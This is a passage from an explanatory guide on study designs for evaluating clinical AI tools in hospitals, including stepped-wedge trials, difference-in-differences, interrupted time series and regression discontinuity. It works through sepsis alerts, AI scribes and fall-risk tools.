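If a tool would cut a complication rate from 20% to 16%, but half of the benefit also reaches the comparison patients, their rate falls to 18%. The trial would then find a difference of two percentage points instead of four. It would need about four times as many patients to detect that difference, and would still estimate only half the tool's effect. Randomising clusters also increases the number of patients needed, by the inflation factor described earlier, which was 1.89 for clinicians with 90 patients each. With that factor, randomising clusters requires fewer patients than randomising individuals once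 more than about 27% of the benefit reaches the comparison patients.

Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. Kosmidis and colleagues describe another trial, in which Barwise and colleagues randomised 35 hospital units. A model picked out patients with complex needs who preferred a language other than English, and their nurses received a chat message about interpreters. If interpreters are scarce, an interpreter who goes to a unit with the tool is unavailable to units without it, so the gap between units widens without any gain for the hospital as a whole. The gap in this trial was small. In-person interpreters saw 44% of patients with the messages and 41% without them (adjusted odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.00).

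| Unit | Contamination | Cost and feasibility | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | High if the same staff treat both groups | Cheap, but the software must hide its output for some patients | A risk score that staff consult once per patient |
| Clinician | Moderate, through shared patients and advice between colleagues | Easy where the vendor sells individual licences | AI scribes |
| Ward | Low, unless nurses or patients often move between wards | Trainers can take one ward at a time, but a hospital has few wards | Alerts that a nursing team shares |
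| Department or hospital | Lowest | Slow and expensive, and few organisations have enough sites | Tools that change a whole service |

The best unit to randomise is usually the smallest one at which contamination between groups is tolerable. An AI scribe mainly helps the clinician who uses it, so there is little reason to randomise whole clinics. An alert sent to a charge nurse affects everyone on her ward, so it makes more sense to randomise wards.

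### Parallel groups and the stepped wedge

In a parallel-group pilot, half of the wards get the tool at the start and the rest go without it until the pilot ends. Both halves go through the same winter and staff shortages, so comparing them directly is fair.

In a stepped-wedge rollout, all the wards start without the tool, and the hospital introduces it to them in random order until every ward has it. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, considered the design particularly relevant where people expect an intervention to do more good than harm, or where delivering it everywhere at once is impossible. Hospitals often introduce software ward by ward anyway because they have a limited number of trainers, so randomising the order takes little extra effort.

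The main complication is that outcomes can change over time for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose four wards adopt an alert one by one over five periods. The alert has no effect, but mortality falls from 10% to 8% because infection control improves. The bold figures are for periods in which the ward has the alert.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
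| Ward A | 10% | **9.5%** | **9%** | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Ward B | 10% | 9.5% | **9%** | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Ward C | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Ward D | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 8.5% | **8%** |

Average mortality is 8.5% across the ten ward-periods with the alert and 9.5% across the ten without it. The alert appears to save one patient in 100 only because most of the ward-periods with it came late, when mortality was lower in every ward. Comparing wards within the same period avoids this error and shows no difference. In period 3, mortality is 9% both in wards A and B, which have the alert, and in wards C and D, which don't. The difference is also zero in periods 2 and 4. Periods 1 and 5 can't be used for this comparison because all four wards are in the same condition.

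Comparisons within a period can go wrong too if the wards differ. If ward A treats sicker patients and its mortality is always two points higher, then in period 2 it will have 11.5% with the alert while the others have 9.5% without it, and the alert will look harmful. The standard model allows for both time and ward:

outcome = period effect + cluster effect + tool effect + error

The period effect is common to all wards in that period. The cluster effect is a ward's lasting difference from the others, and the tool effect counts only in ward-periods with the tool. The error is whatever remains. In this example, the model assigns the fall from 10% to 8% to the periods and the extra two points to ward A, which leaves nothing for the alert. (For deaths, analysts usually add the effects up as log odds, not percentages.)

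### Transition periods and small numbers of wards

When a ward switches to a new tool, staff are still learning the software, and some patients admitted before the switch go home after it. Researchers therefore often exclude each ward's first days or weeks with the tool as a transition period. In a trial of digital support for tuberculosis treatment at 18 Ugandan health facilities, the main analysis left out the month in which each facility switched. This exclusion removed 311 of 2,224 patients, according to figures in a reanalysis by Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*. A hospital should fix the length of the transition period in advance so that it can't later extend the period to exclude weeks with bad results.

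Four wards can adopt the tool in only 24 possible orders. Even if the actual order makes the tool look better than any other order would, the probability of such a result from a useless tool is one in 24, or 4.2%, just below the usual 5% threshold. The standard model can produce smaller P values, but it relies on assumptions about how wards vary that cannot be confirmed with only four wards. Eight wards that switch in pairs allow 2,520 orders.

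### When the effect depends on time since adoption

The standard model assumes that the tool has the same effect from a ward's first period of use onward. In practice, staff may learn to use an alert better, or they may start to ignore it. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, showed that when the effect changes over time, the model estimates a weighted average of the effects at each length of use. The weights are far from equal, and some can be negative.

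The same four wards and five periods could also be used to test an alert that works only after practice. This alert does not change mortality in a ward's first period of use, but lowers it by one, two and three percentage points in the next three. The weights below come from the formula that Kenny and colleagues derived.

| | First period of use | Second | Third | Fourth | Average fall in mortality |
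|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fall, in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weights if a ward's results in different periods are unrelated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights if they have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

In the last row, an alert that lowers mortality by 1.5 points on average appears to raise it by a quarter of a point. A correlation of 0.5 between a ward's average results from one period to another is not unusual, since an intracluster correlation of 0.01 is enough to produce it when each ward has 100 patients per period.

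The negative weights arise because the model also uses wards that already have the tool as comparisons. In period 5, ward D has just started, and the model compares its progress partly with that of ward A, which is in its fourth period of use. Ward A is still improving as its staff learn. The model includes that improvement in the general trend, so ward D, which has gained nothing yet from the alert, seems to fall behind.

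The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each length of use and average them, though the result is less precise. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite a finding that keeping the same power commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times the sample size. They also reanalysed a trial in which hospitals withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from 12 wards. Using the standard model, they estimated that stays became about 12% longer. When they averaged the separate effects, the estimate was about 26%.

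A tool's effect can also change with the calendar date, for instance when a vendor updates the software on every ward on the same day. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that an analysis designed for one kind of change can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the other kind is present. The data from the 12 wards could not show which kind had occurred.

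A hospital can make the analysis easier by keeping some wards without the tool until the end, so that every period has a comparison. Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculate that if five of the 12 wards had kept their weekend services throughout, the averaged estimate would have been as precise as one from a full stepped wedge with about 21 wards.

Failing to detect a change in the effect is weak evidence that the effect is constant. In the tuberculosis trial, a test for such a change had a 37% chance of detecting variation so large that the standard model's 95% confidence interval would have contained the true average effect only half the time.

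### The Wisconsin scribe trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, by Afshar and Baumann, describes a stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe from the company Abridge at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The researchers randomised 66 outpatient practitioners, mostly physicians, to three waves of 22, 21 and 23. Each practitioner was a cluster, and all of them had the scribe by the end of the 24-week trial.

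*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations to Monitor and Evaluate Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the hospital ran a separate implementation phase before the trial. During that phase, the share of diagnosis codes that the note supported fell from 79% to 35%, then recovered after the team changed the note template. If this had happened during the trial, the first wave would have tested a different tool from the third.

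Sources differ on when the waves started. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the registry record, which lists weeks 7, 13 and 19, while Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* gives weeks 1, 7 and 13. The registry's dates fit the usage figures better. They imply that practitioners had the scribe for half of all practitioner-weeks. With median use at 71% of notes, that works out at about 36% of all notes in the trial, compared with an actual share of 38%.

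Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports the main results.

| Outcome | Effect of the scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and disengagement (five-point scale) | −0.44 points | −0.62 to −0.25 |
| Professional fulfilment (five-point scale) | +0.14 points | 0.004 to 0.28 |
| Time on notes | −0.36 hours a day | −0.55 to −0.17 |
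| Work outside working hours | −0.50 hours a day | −0.90 to −0.09 |

Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, correctly list the gain in fulfilment as non-significant despite its P value of 0.04. The trial had two primary outcomes, fulfilment and the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the researchers split that 5% evenly between the outcomes, so each needed a P value below 0.025. The combined score met this threshold (P < 0.001). The 95% interval for fulfilment excludes zero, but the matching 97.5% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.30.

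The saving of 0.36 hours a day on notes, about 22 minutes, held up when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. The saving outside working hours was less robust. It shrank from 30 minutes to 11 and was no longer statistically significant when they removed the top 3%. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe cut documentation by 30 minutes a day, which matches the after-hours result rather than the saving on notes.

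The Wisconsin saving of 22 minutes a day is nearly three times that implied by the Nabla result in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, the parallel-group trial at UCLA. The Wisconsin practitioners used their scribe for more than twice as large a share of their work as the Nabla group did, which could account for much of the difference.

The third wave happened to start worse off, with more burnout and an average fulfilment score of 3.08, against 3.66 in the first wave and 3.56 in the second. These practitioners also spent the longest time without the scribe, so comparing people only within each period would have made the scribe look better than it was. The model's term for each practitioner removes most of that difference by comparing their scores with their own earlier ones. However, it doesn't correct for expectations. As at UCLA, everyone who answered the surveys knew whether they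 had the scribe, and according to the registry's dates, the third wave had waited 18 weeks for it.

Afshar and Baumann looked for changes in the scribe's effect over time and found none. They could easily have missed one, because the trial had only 66 people and everyone had the scribe in the final period.

### The septic-shock alert trial

Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, tested an alert for children at high risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Two machine-learning models estimated the risk from the electronic record, one on arrival and one after two hours. The trial ran in four children's emergency departments in Colorado over five ten-week periods, from March 2022 to March 2023. The registry record, as Syfrah reproduces it, has the same grid as the four-ward example, with no department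 using the alert in the first period. The software ran silently in departments still waiting for the alert.

Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 involved a child of eligible age with suspected sepsis. The primary outcome was treatment with both an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected. This happened for 39.0% of the 979 children in the alert group and 38.9% of the 352 in the comparison group (adjusted odds ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.88). Children in the alert group did not get antibiotics significantly sooner, and shock was no less common among them.

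The two percentages are almost identical, but the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Starting from 38.9%, the confidence interval includes any change between a fall to about 28% and a rise to about 54%. Half of the department-periods had no alert, but they supplied only a quarter of the children, so the comparison group was small. This may be because busier departments switched early, or because staff suspected sepsis more often in the last two periods, which fell in autumn and winter.

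The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. Both eligibility and the one-hour clock depended on clinicians suspecting sepsis. If the alert made them suspect it sooner, the clock also started sooner, and a child could have received antibiotics earlier without counting as a success.

Scott offers a simpler explanation in CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), where she and a colleague point out that these hospitals had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, so the alert had little to add. They think it might do more in hospitals without such a programme. Their explanation is plausible, but only 39% of cases received early treatment, which was the trial's measure, so there was still plenty of room for improvement. Clinicians liked the alert as an unobtrusive safety net, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial.

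### Objections to the stepped wedge

A stepped wedge puts the tool on every ward before anyone has analysed whether it works. In the four-ward example, ten of the 20 ward-periods have the alert, the same number as if two wards had used it throughout, but all four teams have to learn it. A parallel-group pilot gives the tool to only half of the wards and can often finish sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for each step.

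Supporters answer that the hospital was going to introduce the tool anyway. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) accepts this argument only in part. If the main purpose is to find out whether something works, the paper argues, there must be real doubt about its benefit to justify making some wards wait. It finds the design most convincing where an organisation has already decided to phase in the change for practical reasons. By that standard, the design suited the Wisconsin scribe, which practitioners could leave switched off. It is less suitable for a sepsis alert that could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, unless the hospital is prepared to halt the rollout between steps when a balancing measure passes its limit.

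The other main objection is that the result depends on a model of time. A parallel-group pilot does not need one because both groups are in the same period, but in a stepped wedge the treated data come later on average. Davey and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, reviewed ten completed analyses and found that one made no allowance for time trends and only six reported how the outcome had changed over time. Kotz and colleagues had already published a critique in 2012, titled *Use of the stepped wedge design cannot be recommended*.

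Hargreaves and colleagues reply that a well-run stepped wedge still gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations. They advise basing the main analysis mostly on periods in which some clusters have the intervention and others do not. They also want researchers to report the comparison within periods next to the model's estimate, because only the within-period comparison rests on randomisation alone. If the two disagree, the trend or the model needs a closer look. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) presents a reporting standard that did not exist when Davey and colleagues did their review.

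A randomised rollout is also hard to run. Trainers have to repeat the same sessions for months, support work grows with every step, and a ward manager who is keen to start has to accept a late place in the order. If the hospital lets her start early, it loses the benefit of randomising.

Holding some wards back answers much of both main objections. A hospital with 12 wards could introduce the tool in two wards a month for four months, then analyse the results before introducing it in the last four. In each of those months, some wards would have the tool and others would not, and the hospital could still decide not to extend it to the remaining wards.

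## Evaluating a rollout that was not randomised

Many hospitals never randomise a rollout. They switch the software on everywhere on the same day, or give it first to the wards that asked for it, and only later look for a comparison. The easiest comparison is with the hospital's own past, but it is also the weakest. Kosmidis and colleagues did not accept uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons as causal evidence in their review.

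### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

An outcome can improve after a launch for reasons unrelated to the tool. It may already have been improving, as mortality was in the four-ward example. Sepsis patients die more often in winter, so if an alert launches in March, mortality will tend to fall by August even if the alert has no effect. The hospital may also have started other projects, such as a campaign for earlier antibiotics.

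Changes in coding are harder to notice. In Massachusetts, recorded sepsis hospitalisations more than tripled in a decade, and Biesack (2026) asks in *Beyond the Alert* how much of such growth reflects illness and how much reflects documentation. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a month, and 15 of those patients die. After an alert is introduced, doctors also label 25 milder infections as sepsis, and one of those patients dies. Recorded mortality falls from 15% to 12.8% (16 of 125), although no patient's outcome has changed. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this error.

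Regression to the mean occurs when a hospital launches a tool in response to a bad spell. If 12 identical wards each average five falls a month, the worst of them will typically record about nine in any given month by chance. If the hospital then pilots a fall alert on that ward, the count will probably return to about five, and a useless alert will seem to have prevented almost half the falls. A baseline of a year or more, fixed before anyone picks the ward, gives a fairer starting point.

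Even a clear improvement can be hard to interpret. In *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) report that pathologists at a hospital laboratory in Antwerp ordered fewer extra stains and finished prostate biopsies sooner after an AI image reader went live. But the new system also filled in part of the pathologist's report. Some of the time saved could have come from this feature, which would have been useful even with a mediocre image reader.

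### Difference-in-differences

If some wards don't have the tool, the hospital can subtract their change over the same period:

effect = (tool wards after − tool wards before) − (comparison wards after − comparison wards before)

*Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* (Cho, Jin and colleagues, 2021) provides four real numbers for this formula. At a 900-bed public hospital near Seoul, nurses in six units received a machine-learning prediction of each patient's fall risk every morning. When they opened the record of an at-risk patient, an alert led them to a list of suitable precautions. Six other units kept the existing checklist. The table gives average falls per 1,000 patient-days.

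| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six units with the tool | 1.92 | 1.79 | −0.13 |
| Six comparison units | 1.95 | 2.11 | +0.16 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.29 |

The estimate is 0.29 fewer falls per 1,000 patient-days, or about 14% fewer than expected. More than half of this difference comes from the rise in the fall rate in the comparison units.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. They may start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. Nobody can observe how the units with the tool would have changed without it, but a hospital can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rollout. This check needs monthly data, because the four before-and-after averages include only one earlier figure for each group.

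A large health system can compare hospitals that have the tool with hospitals still waiting for it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rollout by Escobar and colleagues (2020) across 19 US hospitals, in which remote nurses reviewed hourly deterioration scores. Among patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the alert system was live (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Because the launch order was not random, the estimate depends on the waiting hospitals being a fair guide to what would have happened at the live hospitals without the alert system.

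### Interrupted time series with a control group

An **interrupted time series** uses the monthly figures to estimate the trend before the launch, any sudden change in level at the launch, and any change in slope afterwards. A control group helps reveal whether something else happened at the same time. Cho and colleagues had 16 months of data before the launch and 24 after it, and they adjusted for the month of the year.

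Falls dropped by 29.7% immediately in the units with the tool (P = 0.04) and by 16.6% in the comparison units (P = 0.20). A P value above 0.05 does not show that falls stayed level in the comparison units, where the drop was more than half as large. Relative to the change in the comparison units, falls in the units with the tool dropped by about 16%. A joint analysis found a significant difference between the groups (P = 0.014).

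This design assumes that the earlier trends would have continued and that other events affected both groups alike. The monthly data cast some doubt on both assumptions. Before the launch, falls were drifting down in the units that later got the tool and up in the others. Neither trend was statistically significant, but if both were real, the simple difference-in-differences would have shown a benefit even if the tool had no effect.

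Other events also affected the groups unequally. A month into the study, one unit from each group moved to a new location, with changes in its nurses and patients. Falls then rose markedly in the relocated unit that used the tool and only slightly in the relocated comparison unit, which would hide some of the tool's benefit. Managers of the comparison units also took part in the hospital's improvement work and may have copied parts of the intervention.

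Cho and colleagues matched the units on fall rates and unit characteristics, but 24% of patients in the comparison units had a history of falls, against 12% in the tool units. Because of such differences, they conclude that only the before-and-after comparison supports the tool, although that is the weaker design.

The drop in falls also came long before the change in care that was supposed to cause it. During the first year, nurses in both groups recorded almost no precautions aimed at a patient's particular risks. By the last six months, 29.5% of at-risk patients in the tool units received them, against 18.1% in the comparison units. Greater awareness of falls may have reduced them sooner, but the early drop could also have been a coincidence.

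### Regression discontinuity at an alert threshold

Many alerts fire when a score reaches a fixed value. If that value is 65, a patient who scores 66 triggers an alert and one who scores 64 does not, though the two are usually much alike. Comparing such patients is close to running a small randomised trial at the threshold. In a **regression discontinuity** analysis, researchers fit one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and take the gap between the lines at the threshold as the alert's effect.

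*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this to four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were meant to hold a short huddle and go through a checklist of possible causes. The outcome was an escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

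Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert and huddle reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), or about one fewer escalation for every ten patients.

The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 65. Gallo and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They looked for an unusual pile-up of patients on one side of the threshold, which would suggest that someone had manipulated the scores, and found none.
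- They tested for jumps in age, other illnesses and the timing of the highest score. None was statistically significant.
- They repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated silently. Escalations were 2.7 points higher above the threshold, a difference that chance could explain.

The result is less secure than these checks suggest, because the confidence interval includes zero when the window is wider than nine points on either side. The estimate for deaths was 0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher, so the study gives little information about mortality.

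The 10.4-point estimate applies to patients whose highest score was close to 65. More than half of those who reached 65 peaked above 72, outside the window. Staff may already have recognised that these patients were deteriorating, in which case the alert would help them less. Patients with much lower scores may have too little risk for an alert to reduce. A hospital therefore can't multiply 10.4 points by its total number of alerts, or assume the same benefit if it moves the threshold to 50.

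Escalation is also an ambiguous outcome. If a huddle brings the doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is just as ill. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports more calls and fewer deaths with a different system, which called the team automatically. A hospital should decide in advance whether it expects good care to produce more calls or fewer.

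### TREWS: prompt teams and slow ones

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each warning. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals and analysed 6,877 sepsis patients it had flagged. Mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) gives the adjusted absolute difference as 3.3 percentage points.

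All of these patients had the alert. The study compared those whose teams responded promptly with those whose teams did not, so it did not estimate how installing TREWS affects hospital mortality.

Whatever makes a team respond slowly may itself affect survival. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are flagged, half on quiet shifts and half on busy ones, and prompt confirmation makes no difference to any of them.

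| | Prompt: deaths / patients | Slow: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts (12% die) | 48 / 400 | 12 / 100 |
| Busy shifts (18% die) | 36 / 200 | 54 / 300 |
| All | 84 / 600 (14.0%) | 66 / 400 (16.5%) |

Mortality looks 15% lower with prompt confirmation because prompt confirmation was more common on quiet shifts. An analyst who knows which shifts were busy can correct for this, but hospitals rarely record everything that slows a team down. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, however, the comparison will understate the benefit of speed.

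Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* acknowledges that overwhelmed teams could explain part of the difference and reports that the researchers described an association. Roy Adams, the lead author, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. Their case is reasonable, though limited. Earlier treatment of sepsis probably saves lives, and the result gives a hospital that already uses TREWS good reason to follow up unanswered alerts.

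Later accounts have left out the caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, and the trade magazine 24x7 reported that the technology "has reduced mortality rates by 18%". In April 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared the sepsis device of Bayesian Health, which sells the technology. The FDA found the device substantially equivalent to ones already on the market, but that finding does not show whether it reduces deaths. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device.

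Researchers still use the same kind of comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) divided 2,906 ward patients who had an alert by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those who were and 2.07% of those who were not, or about 15 patients against 31. Dividing patients this way can make the staff response look beneficial even if it had no effect. A patient who arrests two hours after the alert, before anyone has reassessed her, is counted in the comparison group. With so few arrests, a handful of such cases would account for much of the difference unless the analysis allowed for them.

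### COMPOSER: a modelled counterfactual

COMPOSER is a deep-learning sepsis model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before its launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the next five months.

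Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The well-known figure of 17% comes from comparing the actual rate with a projection. The team fitted a statistical model to monthly mortality before the launch and projected it forward, allowing for season, trend, COVID-19 and patients' age and severity. This projection is a **counterfactual**, an estimate of what would have happened without the alert. The projected rate was 11.4%, so actual mortality was 1.9 points lower, or 17% in relative terms, which corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than projected.

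More than half of the claimed effect therefore comes from the model's projection that mortality would have risen. A rise is plausible, since the five months ran from December to April. But the model's estimate of the effect of winter was based on two winters, one of them incomplete and both during the pandemic.

The 95% interval that Boussina and colleagues give for the projected rate, 9.8% to 13.0%, also looks too narrow. It allows for 1.6 points either way, but chance would move the death rate among 1,152 patients by about 1.8 points either way even if the projection were perfect.

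They make a substantial case for the result. They know of no other quality projects in the same period, and patients before and after the launch had similar severity at the onset of sepsis. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a projected 48.4%, and organ function was slightly better after 72 hours. When nurses answered an alert by saying they would notify a doctor, patients got antibiotics sooner. (This last comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study, because nurses chose whom to escalate.)

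However, the improvement in treatment seems too small to have saved 22 lives. An increase of five percentage points among 1,152 patients means that about 58 more people completed their treatment. If that were the only source of benefit, it would have had to save more than a third of them. Other patients may have benefited from faster antibiotics even if this did not affect whether they completed treatment, but 22 lives still looks like an overestimate.

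Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more disadvantaged patients. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that patients at the other hospital, a specialist referral centre, may have had illnesses that timely treatment could not overcome. It adds that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew they were being watched. The COMPOSER study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Boussina and colleagues recommend, but a hospital should not plan for 17% fewer sepsis deaths based on this study.

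The San Diego team has since added a language model to help with uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), the team's paper on that system, describes the 17% as an association within a quality-improvement initiative. Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and included no randomised trial of either TREWS or COMPOSER. They did not pool the two mortality results because one compares responses to an alert and the other compares periods, so an average would not estimate a single effect.

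Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts offer firmer evidence of more modest benefits. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports an emergency-department trial in which 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60% without it. In a US trial of 598 patients that Taj and colleagues reviewed, an alert that automatically notified a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients with the alert spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, and those without it spent 22.5.

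### When staff and infections cross wards

Sometimes a hospital has a good reason not to randomise. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital used a model to identify patients at high risk of infection. *C. difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics, and spreads as spores that alcohol gel does not kill, so alerts in ten units prompted clinicians to order soap-and-water handwashing for high-risk patients and to reconsider their antibiotics. Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw a high-risk flag on their usual review screen, and doctors on the project reviewed the records of the patients at highest risk.

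Randomising patients or clinicians would not have worked, because preventing one patient's infection also protects others. Randomising wards would have been little better, since staff and patients moved between them and the pharmacists worked across the whole hospital.

Tang and colleagues compared the year before the rollout with 2023. The raw rate of *C. difficile* infection rose from 5.0 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days. But the earlier year had more COVID-19 patients, many of whom had not recently been in hospital and were at lower risk of *C. difficile*. After the team matched the earlier patients to those of 2023, the earlier rate became 5.76, and the estimated change went from a 13% rise to a 2% fall. The interval around that estimate runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 20%.

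A modest benefit would have been almost impossible to detect. At its threshold, the model was expected to flag only 31% of the patients who would become infected. If the precautions prevented 30% of the infections in these flagged patients, total infections would fall by about 9% (13 or 14 cases a year), plus any that those patients would have passed on.

The evidence on prescribing is stronger. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic that the project aimed to reduce, fell from 59.2 to 49.6 treatment days per 1,000 patient-days. It fell by 16.8% among high-risk patients and did not change significantly among low-risk patients. The low-risk patients serve as a rough control group, since a general shift in prescribing should have affected both groups. However, other antibiotic projects were under way, and they may also have focused on high-risk patients.

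The handwashing part largely failed. Observers found that few staff followed the signs on patients' doors, and six of the 17 clinicians interviewed tended to ignore the alerts. All seven pharmacists interviewed had contacted care teams because of the flag. A group with many hospitals could test such a programme by randomising whole hospitals. A single hospital can plot its monthly antibiotic use and infections over several years and compare them with those of a similar hospital without one.

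### Choosing a design

The best evaluation design depends on how the hospital introduces the tool to its wards and which data it has kept. The hospital will have more designs to choose from if, before launch, it starts storing every score, including those too low to trigger an alert, and keeping a dated list of ward moves, staffing changes and other projects.

| Rollout | Suitable design | What has to be true | Check |
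|---|---|---|---|
| The order of wards is still open | Randomised order, such as a stepped wedge | The tool has little effect on waiting wards | Track staff and patients who move between wards |
| Some wards have the tool, with only a few measurements | Difference-in-differences | Both groups would have changed equally without it | Compare their changes over earlier periods |
| Some wards have the tool, with a year or more of monthly data before and after | Interrupted time series with a control group | Earlier trends would have continued, and other events affected both groups alike | Review the list of events and test a false launch date |
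| Every ward gets the tool at once, with long monthly records | Interrupted time series, with another hospital as control | The same, for the two hospitals | The same, using events at both hospitals |
| An alert fires at a fixed score | Regression discontinuity | Patients just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike | Look for bunched scores, unequal patients and an "effect" during silent running |
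| Staff or infections cross wards | Comparison of whole hospitals | The hospitals would have followed similar trends | Compare several earlier years |
| Every ward gets the tool at once, with short records | Before-and-after comparison, for monitoring only | Nothing else changed | No check can establish this |

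## Separating workflow effects from clinical effects

A fair comparison between wards with and without a tool can show whether the work changed and whether patients did better. Penda's clinicians earned better ratings with AI Consult, but treatment failed about as often as without it. Measures of the work itself can also differ, as at UCLA, where physicians felt less burdened when they used an AI scribe, though it saved them hardly any time. But the comparison does not separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the training, staff and protocol introduced with it, as with the delirium alert and its prevention bundle. If the protocol produced most of the benefit, the hospital could keep it and stop paying for the software.

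### What the algorithm adds

A protocol can change care a good deal without any algorithm. *Implementing a Collaborative Sepsis Protocol on the Time to Antibiotics* (Rehmani, Memon and Al-Gammal, 2014) describes a Saudi emergency department where the mean time from recognising severe sepsis to the first antibiotic fell from 140 minutes to 68 after staff adopted a protocol. The before-and-after comparison had only 47 patients in the earlier group, so the true effect may be smaller. But if the department had installed a prediction model in the same week, people would probably have credited the model. In the randomised trial of 598 patients that Taj and colleagues reviewed, the sepsis flag and the automatic message to a pharmacist always came together. Antibiotics may have come sooner because the software detected sepsis or because a pharmacist followed up on the order.

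A **two-by-two factorial** trial can separate such components. The hospital randomises wards to an alert or no alert and, independently, to a response protocol or no protocol. On wards with only the protocol, nurses start it when they suspect sepsis themselves. The table gives invented results for the share of sepsis patients who receive antibiotics within an hour.

| | No protocol | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
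| No alert | 50% | 60% |
| Alert | 52% | 70% |

A pilot that introduced the alert and the protocol together would show a gain of 20 percentage points. The factorial trial shows that the protocol adds ten points on its own and the alert only two. The other eight points are an **interaction**, the extra gain from having both (70 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 8). Averaged over wards with and without the protocol, the alert adds six points, but no ward would see that gain. The alert should add ten points in a hospital that already has the protocol and two in one that doesn't.

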